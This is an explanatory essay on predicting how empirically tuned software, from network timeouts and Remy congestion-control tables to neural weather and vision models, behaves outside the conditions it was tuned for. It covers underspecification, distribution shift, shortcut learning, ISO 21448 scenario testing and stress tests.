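# Predicting how empirically tuned software behaves outside the conditions it was tuned for

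## Tuned software and the conditions it was tuned for

In empirical tuning, developers try settings, rules or numerical weights on sample conditions and keep those that score best. Machine learning is the best-known form, but an engineer who adjusts a waiting time after looking at last month's measurements does the same thing on a small scale. Tuned software now runs in network equipment, weather services, driverless cars and chatbots. It often works very well in conditions like the samples, but in other conditions it may keep working, fail mildly or do something nobody foresaw. The people who rely on it would like to know in advance which will happen.

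The alternative to tuning is to derive a program from a specification, a statement of the right output for every permitted input. For example, the Gregorian calendar adds a day to every year divisible by four, except century years not divisible by 400. A programmer who translates that rule into code has a reason to trust the code for the year 2700, even if nobody has used it for that year. A programmer who instead looks for the simplest formula that fits every year from 1901 to 2099 will find "divisible by four". That formula is correct for all 199 years, because 2000 is a leap year under both rules, but it wrongly makes 2100 a leap year. The years 1901 to 2099 are this program's tuned range, meaning the conditions represented by the data, simulations or trials used for tuning.

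Nobody knows how to write such a specification for recognising a pedestrian, so developers tune the software instead. Much software mixes the two methods. Numerical weather models, for example, integrate the equations of atmospheric motion but approximate processes such as convection with simplified formulas. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* that approximations suited to most weather may do worse in extremes.

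### Three tuned systems, from readable to opaque

When one program calls another over a network, it waits for an answer up to a time limit, called the timeout, and then gives up or tries again. Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* explains how the company's engineers choose the limit. They decide what share of healthy calls they are willing to cut off by mistake, say 0.1%, and set the timeout to the time within which 99.9% of calls are answered. They also have to judge how many retries to allow, and a bad choice can make an overload worse. The resulting rule is easy to read but can still behave unexpectedly. One Amazon system had a timeout of about 20 milliseconds that worked well except just after engineers deployed new software, when a few calls failed. A newly started server had to set up a secure connection, which took longer than 20 milliseconds, and the timeout included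 that setup. Later calls reused the open connection, so the delay rarely occurred in ordinary traffic.

A table of rules found by computer search can be hard to understand. *TCP ex Machina* (Winstein and Balakrishnan, 2013) describes Remy, a program that generates rules for how fast a computer should send data over a shared network. Each rule covers a region of three measurements (two running averages of packet timing, and the ratio of the latest round-trip time to the shortest so far) and specifies three settings for the sender. Remy starts with a single rule for every situation, tries alternatives on simulated networks and keeps the best. It then splits that rule into eight, improves each, splits whichever rule the simulations use most, and repeats. Remy therefore spends most of its search on frequently used rules, and the table stays crudest for rare conditions. A finished table has more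 than 150 rules. Each rule is legible by itself, but the paper says "We don't know for sure" about why the whole table performs so well.

A neural network has no rules to read. It computes its output through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear steps, with millions or billions of weights. Training starts with arbitrary weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to reduce the error between the network's output for an example and the right answer. GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, was trained this way on ERA5, a reconstruction of several decades of global weather. No engineer chose any of its weights, and nobody could tell from reading them what the model will forecast for a storm of unprecedented strength. This opacity makes failures harder to explain, but failures can be hard to foresee even in transparent software. The 20-millisecond timeout was easy to read, which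 helped the engineer who later investigated the failure but didn't help the people who had set the timeout to predict it.

### Training data, test data and what they share

A system could score perfectly on its tuning examples by storing them, so developers tune on only some of their examples, the training data, and keep back the rest, the held-out test data, for a final measurement. The held-out score is a fair estimate of accuracy on new cases, provided that those cases come from the same source in the same proportions. This proviso is usually called the closed-world assumption. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes it as the assumption that training, test and run-time data all come from one distribution, meaning one set of possible conditions, each with its own frequency. The paper also describes training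 data as in effect an encoding of the system's requirements, which would mean that any condition missing from the data is also missing from the requirements.

Even where the assumption holds, the score says little about rare cases. If one road image in ten thousand shows an overturned lorry, a system that misreads every one of them loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. Training that minimises average error has the same weakness, because getting rare events right barely reduces that average. Messori and colleagues give this as a reason to doubt learned weather models in extremes. The term out-of-distribution (OOD) therefore covers both inputs that the tuned range does not represent at all and inputs that it represents too rarely to have shaped the system.

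Many different systems can reach the same held-out score. D'Amour and Heller (2021) call this underspecification in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*. An example simpler than a neural network can show how it happens.

### Two functions that agree where anyone looks

Let the tuned range be the interval from 0 to 1, and consider two candidate programs:

f(x) = x

g(x) = x + 0.2x(x − 0.5)(x − 1)

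The extra term in g is zero at x = 0, 0.5 and 1, and its absolute value never exceeds 0.0097 between 0 and 1. Outside that interval, it grows roughly with the cube of x.

| x | f(x) | g(x) | g(x) − f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2594 | 0.0094 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7904 | −0.0096 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

A test that accepts any answer within 0.01 of the right one will pass both programs at every point of the interval, whichever of the two is correct, so testing a million points instead of ten would not help. A finer tolerance would distinguish this pair, but replacing 0.2 with 0.002 gives a pair that agrees to within 0.0001 inside the interval and still differs by about 6 at x = 15.

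A measurement at x = 3 would settle the matter, as would knowledge from outside the data, for instance that the true relation is a straight line. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) argues that weather models likewise need explicit assumptions about how relationships continue past the data if they are to extrapolate skilfully. The example proves only that the data leave the answer open. It does not make g likely, and a tuning method that favours simple formulas would select f. Whether favouring simplicity is safe depends on what is being modelled, and in the leap-year case it produced the error.

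### How conditions shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the mix of conditions in tuning and the mix in use. For an input x with right answer y, p(x) is how often each input occurs and p(y|x) is how the right answer depends on the input. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines three kinds of shift by which of these quantities changes and which stays the same. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) adds wholly new inputs as a separate kind.

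**Changed inputs** (covariate shift) means that the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the distribution of outputs for a given input, p(y|x), stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it with cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but it looks very different from a cat in a photograph. The same kind of shift occurs when developers tune a camera system by day and operators use it at night.

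**Changed frequencies** (prior probability shift) occur when some answers become more or less common, so p(y) changes, while the distribution of inputs for each answer, p(x|y), stays the same. For example, a screening program might detect 90% of ill patients and wrongly flag 10% of healthy ones. In a specialist clinic where a third of patients are ill, 82% of its alarms are correct. In a general population where one person in a thousand is ill, fewer than 1% are correct, even though the program recognises illness as well as before.

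**Concept shift** is a change in p(y|x), the relation between inputs and right answers. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) describes a traffic-light controller whose input is the number of vehicles in each lane. After traffic patterns change, the same count can lead to a very different situation a few minutes later, so the best signal may differ too. If only p(y|x) changes, each input is as common as before, so checking the inputs alone cannot reveal the problem.

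**Wholly new inputs** (novelty) belong to no category that the developers provided for. A program that must label every picture as a cat or a dog will give a picture of a fox one of those labels. Terminology varies, and Hodge and colleagues class the arrival of a new category as a label shift.

A real change usually falls into more than one of these categories. A car designed for American roads and imported to Britain, an example from Hodge and colleagues, encounters different vehicles, weather and road layouts at once.

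A developer can also set a boundary by declaring an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to operate, such as road types, weather and speeds. This domain can differ from the tuned range, as Hodge and colleagues show with a traffic-sign reader for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the declared domain, but the domain does include a rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images. The developer has in effect promised that the reader can handle this rare sign, even though it is OOD. The reader may also miss a sign because the training settings that gave the best overall score left it unable to recognize that sign. A declaration is therefore useful for showing the public where the developer accepts responsibility, but it is weak evidence about where the system works.

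### Unfamiliar conditions do not always mean failure

Many systems extrapolate well. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, tested models on over 700 tasks. In each, they removed a whole group of materials from the training data, such as everything containing one chemical element, and asked models to predict the energies of that group. In one large database, their strongest model scored above 0.95, on a scale where 1 is perfect, for 85% of the missing elements, but it did badly on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. It usually succeeded because its inputs describe an element by properties such as its electronegativity and its place in the periodic table, and a missing element usually has similar neighbours in the training data. Materials containing an element the model had never seen could therefore still lie within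 the range it was tuned for. Neither the amount of training data nor any chemical attribute the researchers tried fully explained which elements it predicted badly.

Record-breaking weather is a harder test, and experts disagree about how well learned models handle it. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected the places and times at which the weather of 2018 and 2020 broke the local record of the training years, including 162,751 heat records in 2020. Most of the learned models they tested forecast temperature better overall than the leading European physics-based model, but the physics-based model did better on the records at nearly every forecast range. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken, as if their forecasts were capped near the local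 maximum of the training data.

The storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024 does not fit that pattern. It brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over the area around the city, while the maximum in the training data was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that two learned models forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead, while a third, FuXi, stayed below 33 mm. Sun and colleagues argue that the two successful models drew on similar and stronger storms elsewhere in the hemisphere. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers supports this explanation. A model trained without any cyclones of category 3 or above could not forecast a category 5 cyclone, but a model trained without them in only one ocean basin could forecast them there. Sun and colleagues did not repeat the full experiment on the Dubai models because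 retraining them costs too much, so their explanation for Dubai is probable but not proven.

Van Velthoven and colleagues object to Zhang and colleagues' general conclusion. The models in that comparison issue a single forecast close to the average of the possible outcomes, and even a perfect average will fall short on days selected because they turned out extreme. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned systems that forecast a range of outcomes. These beat the physics-based equivalent on heat and cold records in 2022 at almost every forecast range and margin, though their lead shrank for the larger wind records. Zhang and colleagues had foreseen the selection problem and found that the physics-based model still did better when they chose cases by forecast instead of outcome. Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 studies and favour the physics-based models on records for now, but almost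 all the evaluations they relied on used single-forecast models. Being outside the tuned range seems to be a reason for doubt, but how strong a reason depends on what similar cases the data contained, which people often establish only after the event.

### Three questions about failure

A prediction about a tuned system in new conditions can address how often it will fail, what it will do when it fails, or whether anyone will notice in time. An accuracy figure helps answer the first question but adds almost nothing on the other two. If two cars each misread one sign in ten thousand, but one then brakes and the other accelerates, their equal failure rates do not make them equally safe.

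The answers can also differ within one system. For hydrogen compounds, Li and colleagues' strongest model was often far off, but it systematically overestimated the energies, and its ranking of the compounds was still somewhat useful. A chemist who knows this can apply a correction. Sun and colleagues found that FuXi's forecast for Dubai had the right timing and location but far too little rain. Five days before the storm, nothing in the rainfall figure showed that it was wrong, and a city engineer with no other forecast to compare would have prepared for an ordinary wet day.

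## Why good results in normal operation leave other behaviour undetermined

The functions f and g were constructed to agree between 0 and 1, so they don't show whether ordinary development ever produces such a pair. Developers can find out by training a neural network again with a different random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. If they change nothing else, they get a different network, and they have no reason in advance to prefer either one.

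### Fifty networks with the same score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, used this method to look for underspecification. They trained sets of networks that differed only in their seeds, confirmed that they scored about the same on held-out data, and then compared them on stress tests, each representing a specific condition that ordinary test data do not cover. If networks score about the same on the held-out data but disagree on a stress test, the training data and the score did not determine how the system behaves in that condition.

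In the version of their paper circulated in 2020, D'Amour and Heller report training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network for naming the object in a photograph. The copies had different random seeds but learned from the same public collection of labelled photographs, ImageNet, and had practically the same accuracy on its ordinary test pictures. The researchers then tested them on versions of those pictures that a program had pixelated, blurred, or changed in contrast or brightness. On some of these, accuracy varied between copies by orders of magnitude more than it did on the ordinary pictures. A copy's accuracy on one kind of damage could also be a poor guide to its accuracy on another, so a developer could not pick the copy that did best on blurred pictures and expect it to do well on pixelated ones.

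The researchers also took a larger model, BiT, already trained on 300 million images, and varied the seed only in the last stage of training. The 30 resulting networks showed a similar pattern despite the additional data.

In one of their medical experiments, the researchers tested networks that look for diabetic damage in photographs of the back of the eye. The networks had been trained with different seeds, and the test photographs came from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. Performance on these photographs varied more between networks than the ordinary tests had suggested. The team had validated these research systems only on randomly held-out data. Makers of regulated medical devices must do more, including clinical validation, so the experiment is not evidence that hospitals use such systems. It does suggest that a hospital should repeat the validation when it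 buys a new camera.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a better-known problem, a structural mismatch between the training data and the task. If the data suit the task badly, even the best predictor they support will do badly in use. Networks trained from different seeds will then tend to fail in the same way, so a tester can discover the failure by examining any one of them. With underspecification, some of the equally high-scoring networks may work well in the new condition while others do not. A stress test of one network is then little guide to how another will behave, even if the same code and data produced both.

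### What later experiments found

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports a more precise measurement of the effect, from 1,000 networks of a smaller type, ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet with identical settings. The estimated standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on the ordinary test photographs and 0.257 points on a collection of sketches. With spreads of that size, the best and worst of 50 networks will typically differ by about 0.15 points on the photographs and by more than one point on the sketches. The standard deviation was 0.071 points on a newer set of photographs, which its makers intended as a fresh sample from the same source as ImageNet. According to the paper, the reason for the larger spread under distribution shift is unknown.

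Language models show something similar for rare words. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much models trained with different seeds differ in their predictions of the next token (a word or part of a word). The predictions first converged, then diverged sharply, and then slowly converged again, faster in larger models and never in the smaller ones. Predictions also converged faster and more reliably for frequent words than for infrequent ones, which fits the idea that the data determine behaviour only where there are enough of them.

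Changing the seed sometimes makes little difference. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three language models with different seeds on tests of grammar and found that they mostly agreed. They disagreed more on a few constructions, where accuracy also tended to be low, at around 75% when guessing would give 50%. Models that behave alike can still differ internally. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), small language models with different seeds learned to tell the senses of ambiguous words apart at much the same pace, but the components responsible were in different layers. These models have 14 million weights, far fewer than current chatbots. Since larger models reconverged faster in Fehlauer and colleagues' experiment, seeds may matter less at full scale, at least for common text.

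### Shortcuts

Few users would mind a gap of one percentage point on sketches, but two networks with equal scores can differ far more in which clues they rely on. A shortcut is a clue that predicts the right answer in the tuned range but does not cause it. For example, doctors sometimes draw around a suspicious mole in ink, and a network trained on their photographs can learn to look for the ink.

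Suppose that 90% of the cancerous moles in a collection of photographs have ink around them, as do 10% of the harmless ones. A program that detects only ink will be right 90% of the time, both on the training data and on held-out photographs from the same clinics. If another clinic photographs moles before anyone draws on the skin, the program will classify every mole there as harmless and miss every cancer. If 5% of that clinic's moles are cancerous, the program's accuracy will rise to 95%, so anyone monitoring only accuracy will think it has improved.

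D'Amour and colleagues measured how strongly programs built on BERT, an early language model, associated gender with occupation. In ordinary text, a person's occupation is a clue to their gender, so a program can use the association as a shortcut to gain accuracy, even though occupation does not determine gender. In the 2020 version of the paper, the measured association ranged from about 0.3 to about 0.7 among programs trained with different random seeds, while their accuracy on the task was nearly equal. A company that chose among these programs by accuracy would have left the strength of the association almost to chance.

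The same team found that the seed also affected which signals models relied on to predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. Some relied more on physiological signals, which come from the patient's body, and others more on operational signals, which reflect how the hospital works. A model that relied more on operational signals could make worse predictions after a change in ward routine, even if the patients were the same.

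Once a model predicts well from one feature, nothing in ordinary training pushes it to learn another. *Predicting Is Not Understanding* describes a method for finding other features by training several models on the same data under a constraint that makes each rely on different ones. Ordinary training had missed most of the features this method found, and the number of models that can satisfy the constraint measures how underspecified the task is. Combining a well-chosen set of the features produced a predictor that did better on out-of-distribution data. However, someone has to choose that set, and accuracy within the tuned range cannot identify the best model for conditions outside it without further assumptions.

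### When to send a packet

For software that processes photographs or sentences, it is hard to say how far a new condition lies from the tuned range. In a simulated computer network, an experimenter can set the speed of a link to any value. Congestion control, the problem that the Remy program addresses, is therefore a good case for studying how tuned software behaves outside its tuned range.

Computers send data in packets, and several senders often share one slow link, the bottleneck. Packets that arrive faster than the link can carry them wait in a queue, and when the queue is full, the router discards the excess. Each sender must decide when to send another packet without knowing the speed of the link or when the other senders will transmit. It has to infer how crowded the network is, mostly from the timing of the receiver's acknowledgements and from missing ones. A sender can always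 increase its own throughput by sending more, but the network would collapse if every sender did so, so senders need a common algorithm that restrains them.

People have designed many such algorithms. NewReno gradually raises its window, the number of packets that may be awaiting acknowledgement, and halves it when a packet is lost. Vegas also reacts to rising delay, which reveals a growing queue before the router discards any packets. Cubic, the default on Linux, achieves high throughput but tends to fill queues. The designers developed these algorithms without explicitly stating what the algorithms should maximise.

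Winstein and Balakrishnan reversed the order of work. They gave Remy a range of networks and a goal, and the program searched for rules that served the goal. For most of their experiments, each sender's score was

log(throughput) − δ × log(delay)

where δ determines how much delay matters compared with throughput. Because of the logarithm, doubling one sender's throughput exactly offsets halving another's, so the goal favours a fair division. Remy adds up the scores of all senders and tries to maximise the total.

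### Where the search spends its effort

Finding the best algorithm for such a problem is computationally infeasible, so Remy reduces each sender's history to the three measurements described earlier. Each rule sets a multiplier for the window, an amount to add to it, and a minimum gap between packets.

To improve a rule, Remy draws at least 16 networks from the design range, simulates each for 100 seconds, and records the total score. It reruns the same simulations with each of about 100 alterations to the rule, adopts the best one, and starts again from there. When no alteration helps, it moves to the next most-used rule. After every four rounds of this, it splits the most-used rule into eight by dividing each measurement's range at the median of the values that triggered the rule.

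When Remy replaces one rule with eight, the new rules start with the old rule's settings. If the simulated networks never trigger one of the new rules, Remy never alters it, so it keeps settings that suited the more common conditions around it. The finished table still covers every combination of measurements from 0 to 16,384, so a sender receives a definite instruction even when its measurements match a rule that was never triggered. Nothing in the instruction shows whether Remy refined the rule over thousands of simulations or never tried it.

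### Inside and outside the design range

Winstein and Balakrishnan generated three general-purpose tables with different values of δ. They designed all three for networks with 1 to 16 senders, a link speed of 10 to 20 megabits per second and a round-trip time of 100 to 200 milliseconds. Each table took three to five days of processor time to generate. The researchers then tested the tables in a different simulator, to reduce the risk that the results depended on quirks of Remy's own simulator.

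One test network was inside the design range, with eight senders, a speed of 15 megabits per second and a round trip of 150 milliseconds. Another had four senders and replayed the capacity of a Verizon mobile connection, recorded while moving. Its speed, which varied between 0 and 50 megabits per second, and its round trip of 50 milliseconds were both outside the range. The following table compares one of Remy's rule tables with six alternatives, listing how many times higher the rule table's median throughput was and how many times shorter its median queueing delay was.

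| Human design | Throughput, inside | Delay, inside | Throughput, mobile | Delay, mobile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compound | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| NewReno | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Cubic | 1.7 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Vegas | 3.1 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.44 |
| Cubic with sfqCoDel | 1.4 | 7.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| XCP | 1.4 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 0.78 |

The last two designs need special router software, and Remy's senders do not. Inside the design range, Remy's table beat all six on both measures. On the mobile connection, it still had the highest throughput, but most of its leads shrank, and Vegas and XCP had shorter queues. Winstein and Balakrishnan were somewhat surprised that it did so well there. With more senders on the mobile connection, the designs that use router software began to catch up.

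A second experiment gave less favourable results. Remy produced one table for a link of exactly 15 megabits per second and another for speeds from 4.7 to 47. The specialised table had the best score of all at 15, but its score fell quickly at lower and higher speeds. The broader table beat Cubic with sfqCoDel over almost all of its design range and deteriorated outside it. The researchers wrote that exhaustive testing was the only way they knew to predict how the tables respond to unexpected inputs, or whether they "break catastrophically". Others have since tried searching for the worst cases directly.

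### Which conditions are expensive to cover

The obvious remedy is to tune over a wider range. Many engineers expect this to reduce performance, since a design for all networks should perform worse on any one network than a design made for it. Winstein and Balakrishnan had seen signs of such a trade-off. Sivaraman, Winstein and colleagues (2014) tried to measure it in *An Experimental Study of the Learnability of Congestion Control*, using Remy to produce the best table they could for each range.

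Tuning for a wider range of link speeds sacrificed little throughput. At speeds from 22 to 44 megabits per second, a table tuned for 1 to 1,000 came within 3% of the throughput of one tuned for just that range, although its queueing delay was 46% higher. The tables tuned for narrow ranges performed increasingly poorly when the actual speed lay outside those ranges.

By contrast, a table tuned for one or two senders did very badly with 100. It caused long queues or, where the router could discard packets, so many losses that retransmissions outnumbered new packets. A table tuned for up to 100 senders came close to the theoretical ideal over most of that range but wasted capacity when only a few were active. Sivaraman and colleagues explain that a sender should use spare capacity quickly when there are few other senders but hold back when there are many. Extra tuning could not produce a single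 table that did both equally well.

A very small change in the range of round-trip times used for tuning made a large difference to performance. A table tuned for exactly 150 milliseconds worked well from 50 to 250 milliseconds but degraded drastically below 50. A table tuned for 145 to 155 milliseconds worked from 1 to 300 about as well as one tuned for 50 to 250. Anyone judging the first two tables by the width of their tuned ranges would have expected the second to do barely better than the first.

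A wrong assumption about the shape of the network reduced throughput only moderately. On a path with two bottlenecks, a table tuned for one bottleneck achieved 17% less throughput on average than a table tuned for two, but still 7.2 times as much as Cubic.

A wrong assumption about competing traffic had a larger effect. A table tuned only alongside copies of itself got less than its fair share of the link when it competed with a conventional algorithm. A table tuned to expect such competition achieved 36% more throughput than the first table under those conditions, with 37% less queueing delay. Without that competition, however, its queueing delay was more than twice as long as the first table's. Winstein and Balakrishnan had already found that the outcome could depend on how long senders paused between transfers. When their rule table shared a link with Compound and the pauses averaged 200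 milliseconds, the table got 2.12 megabits per second and Compound got 1.79. When the pauses averaged 10 milliseconds, the table got 2.28 and Compound got 3.9.

These results come from simple simulated networks, and a better search program might find tables with other trade-offs. Still, they suggest that tuning for a wider range of conditions sometimes greatly reduces performance, but not always. Before the experiments, few people could have predicted which assumptions would matter most.

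### Rules, a neural network and evolved code

Remy's weakness outside its range might be due to its rule tables. If so, another form of program might extrapolate better. *Generalization in Learned Congestion Control* (Nguyen, Grant and Abraham, 2026), a student course project at Stanford, compared three forms in Remy's simulator. The first was Remy's rule table. The second was a neural network that learned by trial and error, raising the probability of actions from simulations that scored above average. The third was ordinary source code, which a language model repeatedly rewrote while the students kept the best-scoring versions. All three controlled the same settings, and the students tested them on links from 1 to 1,000 megabits per second.

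At 15 megabits per second, a rule table tuned for exactly that speed did best, and the neural network was slightly behind. The network held up a little better at nearby speeds. The evolved code did worse than both at 15 but extrapolated much better to fast links, and its results on slow links were erratic. On the students' scale, 0 means full use of the link with no queue, and each halving of throughput or doubling of delay lowers the score by one point. One evolved program scored between −0.22 and −0.48 from 39 to 1,000 megabits per second, while the score of Remy's rule table fell to −1.88. No method was best both inside and outside its tuned range, and which one extrapolated better depended on whether the new links were faster or slower.

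The comparison was not entirely fair because the methods were tuned at different ranges of link speeds. Code evolution failed to improve its starting programs when the language model was given only a score at 15 megabits per second, so the students gave it scores at six speeds between about 5 and 47. The neural network and one of the two Remy tables were tuned at only one speed. The form of the code probably helped too. All eight final programs estimate how many packets the path can hold by dividing the shortest round-trip time by the average gap between arriving acknowledgements. On a faster link the gap shrinks and the estimate grows with no further tuning, whereas a rule table can only apply the fixed settings stored for those conditions. The students could not tell whether the programs converged on this formula because it is good or because the language model was reproducing familiar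 human designs.

Even a single neural network's rank could change. When the students made its choices less random after training, it did worse at 15 megabits per second but better at higher speeds, so using its score in the tuned range to predict the effect at higher speeds would have given the wrong answer. The students had less computing time for the rule tables than they wanted, and they trained only one table and one network for each training condition. A second run with a different seed might have behaved differently at 1,000 megabits per second, so the ranking may reflect these particular programs more than the methods that produced them.

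## Listing unusual conditions and searching for failures

Winstein and Balakrishnan knew of no way to predict how Remy's tables would behave except exhaustive testing, which is impossible in practice. A tester can instead start by listing the conditions the system must handle and building stress tests for them. A computer can then search for failures in conditions that nobody listed. This search depends on the earlier work because the tester has to tell the computer which conditions are realistic.

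### Writing down the conditions

The car industry has a standard for this work, ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022). It deals with hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle is broken, such as when a working camera system cannot make out a pedestrian in poor light. An older series of standards, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed sensor or a programming error. The subject of ISO 21448 is called the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, and the standard's introduction mentions machine learning as an area where such problems matter.

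A tester needs some structure to avoid forgetting whole kinds of conditions. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, use five layers to describe a driving scenario:

- the course and surface of the road
- its equipment, such as signs and traffic lights
- changes that last longer than a day, such as roadworks
- moving things, such as vehicles, pedestrians and animals
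- the weather

*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) also includes lighting, the driver's behaviour and the limits of the system itself. ISO 21448 also covers misuse that developers can reasonably foresee, such as when a driver stops paying attention while the car steers.

A list of conditions for congestion control would include link speeds, round-trip times, the number of senders and the algorithms competing senders use. Wrong assumptions about the last two badly hurt performance in the experiments with Remy.

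### Why the list is never complete

ISO 21448 divides relevant scenarios into four groups, according to whether developers know about them and whether they make the vehicle behave hazardously. If developers discover that low sun dazzles a car's camera and makes the car brake late, this becomes a known hazardous scenario. They must then estimate how often it will occur and how much harm it could do. If the risk is too high, they can change the system, restrict when it operates or have it hand control to the driver.

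Developers cannot treat unknown hazardous scenarios this way. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains that the standard requires them to evaluate known scenarios explicitly, but to use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is sufficiently low. The number of scenarios in a group does not measure its risk, because one common scenario can cause more harm than a thousand rare ones.

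Nobody can list the unknown hazardous scenarios, because writing one down makes it known. Developers can find some of them, but have no way to find them all. Birkemeyer and colleagues describe a car driving through a city at 20 to 60 km/h while a pedestrian crosses at 2 to 6 km/h. In whole kilometres per hour, that makes 205 combinations. Ten further conditions with ten possible values each would raise the number to about two trillion, and a simulator that ran one per second would need 65,000 years. Testers can run far fewer tests by covering every pair of values instead of every combination, but they may then miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. Any method of combining conditions also leaves out those missing from the list.

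Which scenarios belong in the hazardous group also depends on the system. A scenario counts as hazardous only if it makes the vehicle being tested behave hazardously, so retraining the vehicle's neural network can move scenarios from one group to another. Even two networks that were trained with different random seeds may have different lists of hazardous scenarios.

*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), which discusses an earlier version of the standard, gives inputs outside the training distribution as an example of the unknown hazardous group. But developers may already have identified some of these inputs. They may know, for example, that their data contain no snow. They can also miss a hazard that the tuning data do represent. For example, they may not notice that their network has learned to look for ink around moles, even though thousands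 of its training photographs show such ink.

Birkemeyer and colleagues reviewed 159 articles on generating scenarios and concluded that none of the established techniques met the standard's requirements. The most common technique derives scenarios from recorded traffic, which is realistic but contains only what happened while someone was recording. The standard gives no way to measure how completely a set of scenarios covers the real world, so a developer who has tested 10,000 scenarios cannot say what share of real-world situations they cover.

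*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) criticises ISO 21448 for presuming that developers can write complete enough specifications before they deploy a vehicle. The standard allows for some incompleteness. Before release, developers must set up a process for monitoring vehicles in use, and they may have to reconsider the risk when they discover a new hazard. This helps later drivers, but only after someone has encountered the hazard. In October 2025, ISO marked the standard for revision.

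### Stress tests for the conditions on the list

Developers can make examples of some conditions from data they already have. They can blur, pixelate or darken ordinary test photographs, as D'Amour and colleagues did. The altered photographs don't need new labels, because a blurred photograph of a cat still shows a cat. Developers can also choose the amount of blur and compare the system's answers for the same photograph with and without it, so the cause of any drop in accuracy is clear.

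These artificial corruptions include only damage that someone knows how to program. For example, software can add grey haze to a photograph taken on a clear day. A system that passes this test may still fail in real fog, because the road may also be wet, cars have their lights on and fewer people are out walking.

The alternative is to collect real examples from another place, period or device, such as the eye photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera. These natural shifts can contain changes that nobody would have thought to program. They take more work, because someone has to find and label the examples, and they are harder to interpret. If accuracy falls on street photographs from another country, the reason could be the vehicles, the light, the camera or the way people labelled the pictures. Some of the most important examples, such as a child running in front of a car, are also too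 rare or too dangerous to collect on purpose.

Companies train vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, on enormous and mostly private datasets, so testers can hardly be sure that a model has never seen a given category of object. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for common objects in unusual circumstances. It counts an object as out-of-distribution (OOD) if the object has little to do with the picture's main subject or appears in an unusual form.

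To find such objects, the researchers took everyday and driving photographs in which people had already labelled the objects. Two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, scored how well each picture matched the name of each object in it. A model flagged an object if this score was below 0.05 or if the name of something else scored higher. Objects that both models flagged went into a hard set, and objects that only one flagged went into an easier set. The researchers checked samples of the result by hand. They then asked ten vision-language models whether each picture contained the object and, separately, whether the object was absent, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 50%. The table gives the percentage accuracy of five of the ten.

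| Model | Ordinary objects | Easier OOD set | Hard OOD set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.95 | 73.37 | 65.13 |
| Gemini | 91.12 | 71.78 | 63.54 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 92.73 | 68.65 | 66.26 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 90.35 | 64.65 | 68.70 |
| InternVL2.5 | 91.66 | 72.37 | 58.49 |

These five models score within 2.4 percentage points of each other on ordinary objects, but they are about ten points apart on the hard set. Even scores on the easier OOD set are poor predictors of scores on the hard one, since Qwen2.5-VL scores lowest of the five on the easier set and highest on the hard set.

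Asking the models to work through the question step by step, an apparent remedy, had equally uneven effects. Gemini's accuracy on the hard set rose to 73.45%, but GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary objects fell to 78.13%.

The size of the drop depends partly on how Lin and colleagues built the test. They selected objects that were difficult for two other models, CLIP and BLIP-2, a method that would also tend to select wrongly labelled objects. Replacing these two models with similar ones changed accuracy by at most about two points. Changing the number of models made more difference. Most of the tested models did worse when two models selected the objects, as Lin and colleagues chose, than when one or three did. The results are therefore good evidence that unusual circumstances can cause large errors with common objects, but weak evidence about how often this will happen in use. Most of the tested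 models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Three ways to search

A stress test checks a condition that someone thought of. Many failures need a particular sequence of conditions, such as a link that slows abruptly, stays slow for several seconds and then recovers. A computer can try thousands of these sequences in a simulator, but it needs a way to choose them. The following invented scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, illustrate how much this choice matters.

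| Scenario | Tested controller | Best known alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady link | 90 | 92 | 2 |
| Link with almost no capacity | 3 | 4 | 1 |
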